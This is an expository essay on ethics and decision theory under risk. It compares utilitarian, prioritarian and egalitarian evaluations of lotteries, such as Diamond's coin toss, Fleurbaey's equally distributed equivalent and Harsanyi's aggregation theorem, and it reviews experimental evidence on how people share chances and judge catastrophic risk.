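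Stefánsson would rather give up dominance, which he states in a slightly stronger form: an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. He has an independent argument against it. Suppose Ann likes taking risks with her own welfare and Bob dislikes it. Under one option, Ann has an even chance of 30 or 70 and Bob has 50 for certain. The other option swaps their prospects. Both prefer the first option. But in each state the two distributions differ only in who has which level, for example (30, 50) as against (50, 30). If swapping names makes no difference to how good an outcome is, the two options are equally good in every state, and dominance makes them equally good overall. Stefánsson thinks a planner who reached this verdict would fail to respect Ann and Bob, who both prefer the first option and could have it without making the outcome worse in any state.

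The argument is appealing, but defenders of Ex Ante Indifference cannot use it. Ann and Bob each have an expected value of 50 under both options, so the principle implies the verdict that Stefánsson rejects, and anyone he persuades should also give up the principle.

In another of Stefánsson's examples, a mine has collapsed on one miner, who will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could instead raise each of 100 other miners' chances of never having a fatal accident from 0.98 to 0.9898. The rescued miner would then have the usual 0.98 chance, so both options prevent 0.98 deaths in expectation. Stefánsson favours the rescue because the trapped miner's chances are so much worse, and many people share this intuition. But if we extend the rule of the smaller expected welfare to larger groups, it also favours the rescue over a safety programme that makes the same improvement for 100,000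 miners, which would save 980 lives in expectation. An ex ante egalitarian therefore has good reason to prefer a rule that gives less priority to the person with the worst chances.

### In defence of independence

Harsanyi regarded independence as part of rationality. He called the axioms of expected utility theory "Bayesian rationality" and assumed that people continue to satisfy them when they judge impartially on behalf of society (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2011, *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*). The legal theorist Matthew Adler similarly asks why the norms for evaluating actions should change when the ranking of outcomes is a moral one. Stefánsson answers that a moral ranking, unlike one person's ranking of things to consume, has to respect differences between people. That explains why a planner might care how chances are spread,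 but someone who shares Harsanyi's view can still ask what good Bob's chance did him if the coin lands heads.

Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, tries to explain away the intuition that a coin toss is fairer. He starts from the case in which Ann is sure to win, then supposes that a device selects the winner and that we can read the name on it. If the name is Ann's, nothing has changed. If it is Bob's, an impartial judge should not mind. Hiding the name should make no difference, since the judge's evaluation was the same for either name. A coin that someone is about to toss is in effect such a device, because the way it will be thrown already determines the winner. Fleurbaey thinks a truly random device would make no practical difference either, because we would still know that one person will win and the other will lose.

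The argument depends on the step from the readable name to the hidden one. Fleurbaey justifies this step by saying that we should imitate an omniscient judge whenever we know what the judge would think. This principle is close to statewise dominance, so people who have already rejected dominance in order to prefer the toss will reject this step too.

His other point is more convincing. Diamond does not say why Ann would get the good. If she gets it because she is the niece of the king's butler, the toss is clearly better. If an earlier coin toss picked her, a new toss would plausibly add nothing. This suggests that the coin appeals to us partly because we suspect favouritism, not because we care about chances as such.

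### Fairness as part of the outcome

If favouritism is the problem, perhaps (1, 0) describes the gift to Ann incompletely. Broome argues that Bob is treated unfairly when Ann gets the good without a toss. *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, which opposes lotteries, summarises his view that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When claims are equal but only one person can have the good, he thinks equal chances come closer to this than a direct choice does.

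Suppose the unfairness of giving the good directly to Ann lowers Bob's welfare by 0.2. The gift then yields (1, −0.2), while the toss still yields (1, 0) or (0, 1). The total is 0.8 for the gift and 1 for the toss, whichever way the coin lands. A utilitarian can now prefer the toss without violating independence, statewise dominance or Ex Ante Indifference. The earlier derivation fails because the toss is now a mixture of two outcomes in which both people had a chance, rather than a mixture of two direct gifts.

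Alternatively, we might think the unfairness is bad without making Bob's life worse. Two lotteries could then give everyone the same expected welfare but differ in fairness, so Ex Ante Indifference about welfare would be false. We could restore it by adding fairness as a third attribute, alongside Ann's welfare and Bob's.

One worry is that this makes the axioms trivial, because whenever someone violates independence, we can describe the outcomes more finely until the violation disappears. Broome answers that we may distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Unfairness is such a difference for anyone who thinks it matters.

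Stefánsson accepts that unfairness depends on what might have happened, but he treats this as a relation between outcomes, not a feature of any one of them. He prefers to keep the risks in an option separate from the value of its outcomes, so we can ask what attitude a planner should take to risk. He also thinks the correct way to describe outcomes depends on one's purpose.

Broome's approach also raises a technical problem. The independence axiom applies to mixtures of any two options, including two direct gifts. But if we toss a coin to decide between "Ann gets it and Bob never had a chance" and "Bob gets it and Ann never had a chance", then both had a chance after all. Anyone who describes outcomes this way has to make sense of such mixtures or restrict the axiom.

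### Theories without independence

The other way to defend the coin toss is to keep the simple outcomes and drop independence. The economist Peter Hammond objected in 1983 that this leads to inconsistent decisions over time. Suppose the coin has landed heads and we are about to hand the good to Ann. We now face the original choice between (1, 0) for certain and a toss. If the toss was better before, it seems better now, so we should toss again, and so on forever.

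Fleurbaey reports the answer that economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal gave in 1992. They let the decision depend on the past, so a toss can stop being worthwhile once one has already taken place. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) retell a well-known illustration by the economist Mark Machina in *When Fair Isn't Fair*. A mother has one treat and two children, and she tosses a coin for it. Abby wins. Ben points out that by his mother's own standards another toss would be better than simply giving Abby the treat, and she replies that he has had his chance.

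The mother's answer is sensible and removes the inconsistency, but it does not address the objection from statewise dominance, which concerns a single choice made before anyone tosses the coin.

Grant and colleagues weaken independence more selectively. They use Harsanyi's impartial observer, who imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in the society. She faces one lottery over who she will be and another over what will happen. In earlier work, which they summarise, they required independence only when we mix lotteries over identities and hold the lottery over events fixed. Together with an assumption about how varied people's preferences are, this leads to what they call generalized utilitarianism, in which the observer applies a function to each person's expected utility and averages the results.

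If the function is the square root, this is ex ante prioritarianism with welfare measured on the utility scale, so the observer prefers the toss but violates statewise dominance.

In the 2011 paper, Grant and colleagues also consider observers who satisfy independence for both kinds of lottery. If there are at least three people with sufficiently varied preferences, the only such observers who fit the generalized form are plain utilitarians. So these theories disagree about the coin because they disagree about whether independence applies to lotteries over what will happen, as well as to the imaginary lottery over who one will be.

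### Do people pay to give others a chance?

Several experiments have tested whether people care about chances when only one person can win. Many adapt the dictator game, in which one participant divides something between themselves and a passive partner.

In *'Give me a chance!' An experiment in social decision under risk*, Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010) gave each dictator ten tokens to divide with a partner. The experiment had 128 participants in Amsterdam, counting dictators and partners, according to the full text reprinted in Le Lec's *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (2019). In one version of the game, each token was worth a tenth of a €20 prize. In another, each token gave its holder a 10% chance of the prize, with a separate die for each player. In a third, each token also gave a 10% chance, but exactly one of the two players would win.

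Dictators who care only about the final result, and would rather win than see their partner win, should keep every token when only one player can win. About half of the dictators were selfish throughout. But 35 gave away at least one token when tokens were simply money. With €20 prizes, these 35 gave an average of 2.43 tokens in that version, 1.98 when separate dice meant both players could win, and 1.34 when only one could win. So even when only one could win, they gave up roughly a 13% chance of winning to their partner, though this was less than they gave when both could win.

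In *Dictating the Risk* (2012, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2013), Brock, Lange and Ozbay ran a similar experiment with 152 students in Maryland. Each dictator had 100 tokens to split with a partner. In one version, each token gave a 1% chance of winning $10, and only one player could win. In that version, 43% of dictators gave their partner some chance, and the average gift was 18.04 tokens, compared with 21.07 when each token was worth a certain ten cents.

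Krawczyk and Le Lec mention that some people might give a token just to make a good impression. This is less of a worry in the Maryland experiment, where partners learned only how much they had earned, not what the dictator had chosen. The two teams later disagreed about whether the Maryland data show that people also care about final results, but that dispute does not affect the finding that many people share chances even when only one can win.

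In Diamond's case, however, the person choosing has nothing to gain. Andreoni and colleagues studied a closer case, in which 702 students in San Diego distributed lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya. The family with the winning ticket received $10. A computer had already assigned ten of the twenty tickets, often unevenly, and most participants used the other ten to even out the totals. If the computer had given one family eight tickets and the other two, they gave two to the first and eight to the second.

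The researchers then offered 72 of the participants a larger prize if they would give all ten of their tickets to the family that had received fewer from them. Whichever family won would then get more money. In 75% of the tasks, participants refused to give up their own split for an extra ten cents. In 47%, they refused even an extra $5, which would have raised the prize by half. Participants did not know which photographed family was which, so they had little reason to care who won. If they were indifferent, these refusals violate statewise dominance, at a substantial cost to poor families.

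People are less drawn to lotteries when the candidates differ. In a survey in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* (2025), respondents could either choose which of two patients should get a ventilator or leave it to an equal-chance lottery. They chose the lottery for only 20.3% of the pairs, although 61.6% of respondents chose it at least once. Since the patients had different profiles, the low rate fits the view that a lottery is appropriate only when claims are roughly equal.

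Andreoni and colleagues also tested whether people behave like Machina's mother. After participants had distributed their tickets, some learned that the winning ticket was one of theirs, but not which one, and could then change their minds. If the computer had given all of its tickets to family A and the participant had given all of theirs to family B, this news meant that B would win unless the participant changed the allocation. Many people then split their tickets evenly between the two families. If they had planned this from the start, A would have had a 75% chance, with 50% from the computer's tickets and 25% from the later split.

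Most commonly, in 44.3% of cases, participants first equalised the families' overall chances and then equalised the remaining ones. Only 17.2% of choices equalised the overall chances and stayed that way. Participants who changed their split typically explained that they were still giving both families an equal chance. Many also chose this plan in advance, when the researchers asked how to handle their tickets if one won.

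These participants clearly want to treat people equally whenever they make a choice. But most do not seem to be trying to equalise expected welfare over the whole lottery, because they readily undo that equality later. The results are therefore good evidence that people reject Harsanyi's indifference to the toss, but weaker evidence for ex ante egalitarianism as a view about which lotteries are better.

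## Two people who gain together or gain separately

Diamond's fair coin toss gives Ann and Bob equal chances of the good, but one of them always ends up without it. A fair coin could settle their welfare in either of two ways. Under *together*, both have welfare 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Under *apart*, as in Diamond's toss, Ann has 1 and Bob has 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails.

Each person has an even chance of 1 or 0 under both lotteries. Ex Ante Indifference therefore implies that the lotteries are equally good, and so does Anteriority. Risk neutrality isn't needed for this result, because nobody's prospect changes. Ann's choice between a sure fifty and a toss for a hundred tested only risk neutrality, while this case tests only Anteriority.

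*Ex post egalitarians* hold that a lottery is better, other things being equal, if people's final welfare levels are more equal. They prefer "together" because it never produces inequality, while "apart" always does. Ex ante egalitarians have no reason to prefer either, since Ann and Bob each have an expected welfare of ½ in both.

The contrast goes back to Myerson (1981), *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*. The timing effect means that a verdict about a society can depend on whether we look at people's expectations beforehand or the results afterwards. Utilitarian verdicts don't depend on this, because the sum of people's expected welfare always equals the expected sum of their welfare. Myerson proved that only utilitarian rules satisfy both a linearity condition and Pareto optimality.

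Fleurbaey compares both lotteries with simply giving the good to Ann. He credits this three-way comparison to Broome's 1991 work and to a 1997 paper by the economists Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Smaller expected welfare | Expected welfare of whoever is worse off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gift to Ann | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Apart | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | ½ | 0 |
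| Together | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | ½ | ½ |

Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that the gift is worse than "apart" and "apart" is worse than "together". Neither column gives this ranking, and a utilitarian counts all three as equally good. Ben-Porath and his colleagues proposed a weighted sum of the two kinds of score. With equal weights, the gift scores 0, "apart" ¼ and "together" ½, which matches the intuitive ranking. Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, have a similar aim and add a term for the correlation between people's fortunes. This allows for a preference for "shared destiny" as well as for randomising over unfair allocations.

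The weighted sum has the faults of both its parts. It violates independence and statewise dominance, because it ranks "apart" above getting (0.1, 0.1) for certain, even though (0.1, 0.1) is better than either outcome "apart" can yield. It also violates Anteriority, because it ranks "together" above "apart".

### The expected welfare of the worse-off person

The last two columns of the table apply the same two operations in opposite orders. The smaller expected welfare is found by averaging each person's results and then taking the lower average. The rule in the last column takes the lower welfare level in each outcome and then averages those levels, which gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ for "together" and ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 for "apart."

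This second rule gives each outcome a fixed value and averages those values by probability, so it satisfies independence and both dominance conditions, as the expected square root did for Ann alone. But it violates Ex Ante Indifference and even Anteriority, so a defender of those principles cannot answer the ex post egalitarian by appealing to independence and dominance alone. The smaller-expected-welfare rule satisfies Ex Ante Indifference and Anteriority but violates independence and both dominance conditions.

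### Why correlation matters

Ann wins on heads in both lotteries. Bob wins on tails in "apart" and on heads in "together". The dispute is therefore about whether Bob's gain is worth more when Ann also gains.

Let u be the value of an outcome, with u(0, 0) = 0. Under expected utility theory, "together" is better than "apart" exactly when u(1, 1) is greater than u(1, 0) + u(0, 1). This means that raising Bob from 0 to 1 adds more value if Ann has 1 than if she has 0. An egalitarian thinks it does, because Bob's gain removes inequality if Ann has 1 and creates it if she has 0. Anteriority requires Bob's gain to be worth the same in both cases.

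Economists had already studied this comparison for a single person with several attributes. In 1975 Scott Richard used the term *multivariate risk aversion* for a preference for the "apart" pattern, an even chance of (good, bad) or (bad, good), over an even chance of (good, good) or (bad, bad). Someone with two bank accounts, for example, would probably rather lose one for certain than take an even chance of losing both or neither. Bacchus and Grove's agent, who values wealth more when healthy, has the opposite preference. The ex post egalitarian does too, so both are risk-seeking in Richard's sense.

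Giving priority to the worse off is not enough to produce this preference. An ex post prioritarian who adds up the square roots of each person's welfare gives "together" a score of ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 and "apart" a score of 1. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, make the same comparison for several standard rules and find that utilitarians and both kinds of prioritarian are indifferent. These rules value each person's welfare without regard to anyone else's.

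### The equally distributed equivalent

Ex post prioritarians are as cautious about "together" as they were about Ann's toss for a hundred. Using square roots, they prefer a certain (0.3, 0.3) to "together", even though "together" cannot produce inequality. Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* (2009) looks for a rule that is averse to inequality without being needlessly cautious when everyone shares the same fate. He developed this work in a paper published in 2010.

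The *equally distributed equivalent* of an outcome is the welfare level that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as that outcome. Fleurbaey ranks lotteries by the expected value of this number. With two people and the square root, we average the roots and then square the result:

- (1, 1) has the equivalent ((1 + 1)/2)² = 1.
- (0, 0) has the equivalent 0.
- (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the equivalent ((1 + 0)/2)² = ¼.

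"Together" therefore scores ½, the same as (½, ½) for certain, while "Apart" scores only ¼, the same as (¼, ¼) for certain.

Fleurbaey derives this form of rule from statewise dominance and two undemanding Pareto conditions, without assuming independence. First, replace each outcome by the equal distribution that is just as good. By dominance, the lottery keeps its value. For example, "apart" becomes (¼, ¼) on heads and (¼, ¼) on tails. After this step everyone has the same welfare as everyone else in every state, so the whole population is in the position of one person taking a risk. Fleurbaey's main Pareto condition, which covers only such cases, then ranks the lotteries by expected welfare. (The other condition is that a certain outcome is better than another if it is better for everyone.)

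Utilitarians satisfy these conditions too, with average welfare as the equivalent. They disagree with Fleurbaey only about whether (1, 0) is worth as much as (½, ½).

### When only one person is at risk

Fleurbaey discusses a drawback of his proposal at length. Suppose that Bob has ½ for certain, and that Ann can either have ½ for certain or toss a coin for 1 or 0. Her expected welfare is the same either way and Bob's welfare never changes, but the square-root formula gives the certain option a score of 0.5 and the toss a score of about 0.43. The toss's score is the average of the equivalents of its two possible outcomes, (1, ½) and (0, ½), which are about 0.73 and 0.13.

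If Bob has 0 instead of ½, both of Ann's options score exactly 0.125. So whether Ann's gamble is bad depends on how well off Bob is, even though it doesn't affect him and he may even be dead. Past generations are the clearest case of people who face no risk, and it is strange for their welfare to affect how we evaluate risks to people alive today. Leaving the dead out avoids this, but then the evaluation changes as people die, which Fleurbaey regards as a deep failure of rationality.

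We can avoid part of this drawback by weighting people by rank in each outcome, giving ⅔ to the worse-off person's welfare and ⅓ to the better-off person's. "Together" then scores ½ and "apart" ⅓. The rule penalizes Ann's private gamble only if the result could determine whether she is better or worse off than Bob. If Bob has more than 1, or less than 0, the rule ranks her options equally.

No egalitarian can avoid the cost altogether while respecting dominance. Fleurbaey shows this with three options:

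| Option | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann gambles alone | (4.01, 2) | (0.01, 2) |
| Nobody gambles | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Both share a gamble | (2.99, 2.99) | (0.99, 0.99) |

If only Ann is at risk, it seems we should consider only her expectation, which is 2.01 if she gambles and 2 if she doesn't. So the first option, in which she gambles, is better than the second, in which she doesn't. The second is better than the third, in which both people expect only 1.99, so the first is better than the third. But on heads, the third option gives (2.99, 2.99), which is equal and has almost the same total as the first option's (4.01, 2). The same is true on tails. An egalitarian therefore prefers the third option's result in each state, and by dominance the third is better than the first.

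Fleurbaey gives up the assumption that when only Ann is at risk, we should judge by her expectation alone. He proves that anyone who keeps this assumption along with dominance must accept a weighted sum of people's expected welfare. The proof is a serious argument for the utilitarian side because it doesn't assume that only Ann's and Bob's prospects matter in cases like "apart", where their fortunes conflict.

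### Deciding as if fully informed

Even if "together" is as good as (½, ½) for certain, the ex post egalitarian still needs a reason to rank "apart" lower. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) offer one in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, where they argue against the *ex ante* Pareto principle, which favours whatever gives everyone higher expectations.

Two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. Their utilities come from idealised preferences between gambles, as in Otsuka and Voorhoeve's case of the young adult.

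| Medicine | First state | Second state | Each child's expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

Full sight has utility 1. A child with utility 0.8 can make out basic shapes at a moderate distance, and a child with utility 0.65 can do so only at a short distance. The two states are equally likely.

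If Teresa knew that Adam would get 1 and Bill 0.65, she would choose the equal medicine for Bill's sake, and if she knew the reverse, she would choose it for Adam's. She therefore knows that she would choose it whichever state is actual. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now, because if we know that we would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state, we should rank them that way before we know which state is actual.

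Teresa might defend the risky medicine by telling each child that she did the best she could for them, given what she knew. The reply is that a guardian who knows more is a better guardian. Suppose that the medicine will certainly help Adam and harm Bill's chances, and that Bill's guardian favours it only because he doesn't know this. Teresa, who does know, could not justify her choice to Bill by saying that his guardian approved. The same would be true if she didn't know only because she had skipped a simple check with no drawbacks. In the original case she cannot find out who will lose, but she knows that someone will and that that child's guardian would object if informed.

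The argument assumes that Teresa should prefer two children with 0.8 to one with 1 and one with 0.65. A utilitarian would compare the totals, 1.6 and 1.65, and choose the risky medicine in each state, so the principle of full information gives them no reason to change their mind. But the argument does show that someone who values equality when outcomes are certain can't ignore it when there is risk.

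Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle also doesn't compare "together" with "apart" directly. If we knew the coin would land heads, we would prefer (1, 1) to (1, 0), but if we knew it would land tails, we would prefer (0, 1) to (0, 0), so neither option is better in both cases. The case for "together" therefore needs two steps. First, "apart" is worse than a certain (½, ½), because each of its possible results is worse. Second, a certain (½, ½) is no better than "together", because in "together" both people share the same risk and each has an expectation of ½. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that their principle doesn't cover shared risks, so the second step has to rest on people's expectations.

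### No one has a complaint

A defender of Ex Ante Indifference can reply with the simple argument for the principle, which is that neither Ann nor Bob has worse chances under "apart", so neither has a complaint if we choose it.

Preferring "together" can also mean overruling both Ann and Bob. Suppose the prize under "apart" rises from 1 to 1.9. Each of them then expects 0.95 from "apart" and only 0.5 from "together". The square-root formula gives "apart" a score of 1.9/4 = 0.475, so "together" still ranks higher. If we rank by the expected welfare of the worse-off person, "together" ranks higher however large the prize is, because "apart" always leaves somebody with 0.

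Fleurbaey answers that a person's good depends on the state that actually obtains, not just on the chances beforehand. Someone who knew how the coin would land would not say that "apart" treats both people alike. On this view, Ann and Bob agree because they don't know the outcome, and an evaluator should care more about what they would want if they did. The answer works well when "apart" is compared with a certain (½, ½), because exactly one of them would object to the toss if informed. It is weaker when "apart" is compared with "together". An informed Ann would be indifferent, and an informed Bob would want whichever lottery gives him the prize in the actual state. Bob's two possible complaints are equally likely and concern the same amount of welfare. One outweighs the other only if it is worse for Bob to go without when Ann has something, which is the point in dispute.

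Cibinel bases the complaint on autonomy. Suppose everyone has the same evidence, knows what is good for them and has reasonable attitudes to risk. If they all prefer an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10) to a certain (5, 5), it seems unfair to call their preference ignorant, since the planner knows no more than they do. But if they are all risk-averse and prefer (5, 5), we should respect that too. Cibinel concludes that (10, 0) may be better than (5, 5) in the first case and worse in the second, so welfare levels alone don't determine how good an outcome is. This view keeps both unanimity and dominance by making the value of an outcome depend on people's attitudes to the risk that led to it.

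Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we designate that person, which complicates the claim that Ann and Bob have "the same prospects". Under "apart", "Bob" has an even chance of the prize, but "the person who will lose the toss" has no chance, and that person is either Ann or Bob. Mahtani argues that unless we restrict the descriptions we may use, comparisons of people's prospects give inconsistent results. Defenders of Anteriority therefore need to justify using proper names.

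### Avoiding catastrophes

When the stakes are deaths, some people have the opposite preference. They would rather accept one certain death than an even chance of two deaths or none, to avoid the worst case. This view can be consistent. For example, ranking lotteries by the expected square root of total welfare satisfies independence and dominance, and it gives "apart" a score of 1 and "together" about 0.71.

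The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that this preference conflicts with another natural one, for spreading risk evenly over people. Fleurbaey illustrates the conflict with two people and the number of deaths:

| Option | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob dies for certain | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A separate coin for each person | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |
| One coin for both | ½ | 0 | ½ |

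Each row after the first takes a probability of ½ from one death in the row above and splits it equally between no deaths and two deaths. Suppose an expected utility maximiser cares only about how many people die. If they prefer sharing the risk fairly with separate coins to Bob's certain death, they must also prefer one coin for both to separate coins, and by the same margin, even though one coin doubles the chance that both die.

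Keeney assumed that people's risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend his theorem to dependent risks and show when more correlation between two risks makes the total risk more catastrophic.

Rheinberger and Treich give one travel example that favors splitting up and one that favors staying together. The American president and vice-president do not fly together, so that one crash cannot kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that if a family of four must fly and one of four planes has a defect, they should all take the same plane. Each person's chance of dying is ¼ however they travel. If they take separate planes, one of them is certain to die and the other three to grieve, whereas on one plane there is a ¾ chance that nobody dies and almost no chance that anyone is left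 to grieve.

Neither example is a counterexample to Ex Ante Indifference. Grief lowers the survivors' welfare, so the family's expected welfare is higher on one plane. Losing both leaders would harm millions of other people, whose expected welfare the principle also counts. Fleurbaey similarly notes that disasters that kill most of a population also prevent later generations from existing. He suspects that, apart from such effects, the preference for avoiding catastrophes is an illusion. It seems better for *n* people to have a 1/*n* chance of all gaining $10 than for one of them to gain $10 for certain. By symmetry, the same should hold for losing $10, and for death, which is a bigger loss. The symmetry is open to doubt, though, because someone may care about equality when losses are small but think that sparing as many people as possible from a terrible fate matters more.

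### What people choose

Rheinberger (2010), in *Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion*, notes that many government agencies give large accidents extra weight to reflect society's supposed aversion to them, but that no evidence showed lay people wanted this. Rheinberger and Treich's later review lists 19 sets of results on choices involving deaths. In 13 of them, people tended to accept catastrophe, meaning they preferred the more spread-out distribution of deaths. In three they were averse to catastrophe, and the other three gave mixed results.

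In one of these studies, 222 people compared 25–30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground with the same number of deaths in separate accidents. Of these, 67% thought the separate accidents were worse, and 20% thought the single accident was worse. In Rheinberger's choice experiment on road accidents, the estimated badness of an accident was proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power 0.84. On that estimate, one accident that kills ten people is about as bad as seven that kill one person each.

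Many of these choices don't isolate correlation. In one, 53 people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone an independent 10% risk of death, or give half the islanders a 5% risk and the other half 15%. All but one chose equal risks, but an ex ante egalitarian would do the same because the second option gives people unequal prospects.

A cleaner comparison is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's "Asian disease" problem, in which 600 people are expected to die. Under one programme, 400 die for certain. Under the other, there is a ⅔ chance that all 600 die and a ⅓ chance that nobody does. As long as nobody knows who the 400 would be, each person's risk is ⅔ under both programmes. When the researchers described the results as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when they described the same results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. In a later study that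 mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the certain option. Most people's answers seem to depend on the wording, so they are poor evidence for any settled attitude to correlation.

The evidence on money is also mixed. Rheinberger and Treich cite one experiment in which people preferred their gains to be independent of other people's. In another, people paid more to insure against uncorrelated losses than correlated ones, which suggests that they mind a loss less when others share it. An ex post egalitarian should prefer correlation for both gains and losses.

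Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, compared separate and shared risks of loss with 91 participants, mostly students in Rome. Each had €20 and a 5% chance of losing it all. In one condition a separate draw decided whether each person lost the money, and in the other a single draw decided for everyone in the session. Participants stated the most they would pay to remove each risk. A random price between €0 and €20 then determined whether they bought protection, so they had no reason to misstate the amount. On average they offered €2.21 to remove the separate risk and €1.92 to remove the shared one, although the expected loss was €1 in both conditions.

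Participants were pricing their own risk, not judging impartially between other people. If a loss is easier to bear in company, a person who loses alone is worse off than one who shares the loss, so the two lotteries don't offer the same prospects. The shared risk would then be better under Ex Ante Indifference too.

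## Three people: nine units for one, or two for each

Suppose we can either give Ann a welfare of 9 and leave Bob and Carol with 0, or give all three of them 2. The first option yields (9, 0, 0) and the second yields (2, 2, 2), both with certainty.

A utilitarian prefers (9, 0, 0) because its total is 9 rather than 6. Many people would prefer (2, 2, 2), as would egalitarians and prioritarians of the kinds already discussed. Ex Ante Indifference alone implies nothing about this pair, since Ann's expected value is 9 under one option and 2 under the other. But if we add Pareto, Permutation Invariance and a weak form of dominance, (2, 2, 2) cannot be better than (9, 0, 0) or equally good.

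### The shuffling argument

Assume that (2, 2, 2) is at least as good as (9, 0, 0). Then:

1. Rearranging people leaves (2, 2, 2) unchanged, so by Permutation Invariance it is also at least as good as (0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 9).
2. Consider a lottery, the *shuffle*, that gives each of these three arrangements a chance of ⅓. Since (2, 2, 2) is at least as good as everything the shuffle might yield, by dominance it is at least as good as the shuffle.
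3. Under the shuffle, each person's expected welfare is ⅓ × 9 = 3. By Ex Ante Indifference, the shuffle is as good as (3, 3, 3) for certain.
4. So (2, 2, 2) is at least as good as (3, 3, 3). But by Pareto, (3, 3, 3) is better, which is a contradiction.

Goodman and Lederman prove a general lemma that if two distributions differ for only finitely many people, and one is at least as good as the other, then it gives those people at least as much total welfare. They prove it by rearranging the welfare levels among those people. Suppose that (3, 3, 1) were at least as good as (7, 1, 0). There are six ways to rearrange three people, and the ranking stays the same if we rearrange both distributions in the same way. An equal-chance lottery over the six versions of (3, 3, 1) would therefore be at least as good as one over the six versions of (7, 1, 0). But the first lottery gives everyone an expected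 2⅓ and the second gives everyone 2⅔, so the second is better, contradicting the supposition. People outside the group keep the same welfare throughout, so it doesn't matter how many of them there are.

The lemma does not imply that (9, 0, 0) is better than (2, 2, 2), because the two might be incomparable. But if (9, 0, 0), (0, 9, 0) and (0, 0, 9) are equally good, then by dominance each of them is as good as the shuffle. So (9, 0, 0) is as good as (3, 3, 3), and therefore better than (2, 2, 2). Someone who accepts the other conditions but thinks that (9, 0, 0) is not better must deny that it is exactly as good for Ann to get the nine as for Bob to get it. This denial is hard to believe when the three people are alike in every other way.

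The argument needs the half of dominance on which a certain outcome is at least as good as a lottery if it is at least as good as everything the lottery might yield. Goodman and Lederman's axiom is the other half, on which a lottery is at least as good as a certain outcome if everything the lottery might yield is at least as good as that outcome. This half is not enough for the lemma. Ex ante prioritarianism satisfies it along with Ex Ante Indifference, Pareto and Permutation Invariance, but a version that adds up the square roots of each person's expected units scores (2, 2, 2) at 4.24 and (9, 0, 0) at 3.

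The gap doesn't seem to affect Goodman and Lederman's main theorem, which also assumes *Additive Invariance*, the condition that adding the same amounts to two distributions never changes their ranking. If (2, 2, 2) is at least as good as (9, 0, 0), then subtracting (9, 0, 0) from both makes (−7, 2, 2) at least as good as (0, 0, 0). Shuffling (−7, 2, 2) gives everyone an expected −1, so by their half of dominance, (−1, −1, −1) is at least as good as (0, 0, 0), which contradicts Pareto. But egalitarians have no reason to accept Additive Invariance, since it makes people's starting points irrelevant.

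### Which step to reject

We can split the use of Ex Ante Indifference in step 3 into Anteriority and risk neutrality. Another lottery, the *shared draw*, has a ⅓ chance of (9, 9, 9) and otherwise yields (0, 0, 0). Everyone has a ⅓ chance of 9 in both the shuffle and the shared draw, so by Anteriority the two lotteries are equally good. In the shared draw, everyone gets the same amount whatever the result, so by risk neutrality it is as good as (3, 3, 3).

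If the three arrangements are equally good, we get a chain: (9, 0, 0) is as good as the shuffle by dominance, the shuffle is as good as the shared draw by Anteriority, and the shared draw is as good as (3, 3, 3) by risk neutrality. Here is how four rules score each option, using the square root wherever a rule needs a curve:

| Rule | (9, 0, 0) | Shuffle | Shared draw | (3, 3, 3) | (2, 2, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
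| Utilitarian: total expected welfare | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Ex ante prioritarian: sum of the roots of expected welfare | 3 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 5.20 | 4.24 |
| Fleurbaey: expected equally distributed equivalent | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ex post prioritarian: expected sum of the roots of welfare | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.20 | 4.24 |

Only the utilitarian assigns the same score at every step of the chain. The other three all prefer (2, 2, 2) to (9, 0, 0), but each rejects a different step. The ex ante prioritarian gives up dominance, Fleurbaey gives up Anteriority, and the ex post prioritarian gives up risk neutrality.

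### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion in 1955 from stronger premises. He assumed that each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies expected utility theory, that society's ranking does too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. He concluded that society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities, plus a constant.

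The argument relies mainly on the indifference condition, which is Ex Ante Indifference with utilities in place of welfare. Sen and Weymark raised the question of whether utilities and welfare coincide. Under expected utility theory, only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies such a condition, by the same reasoning as for attributes in general.

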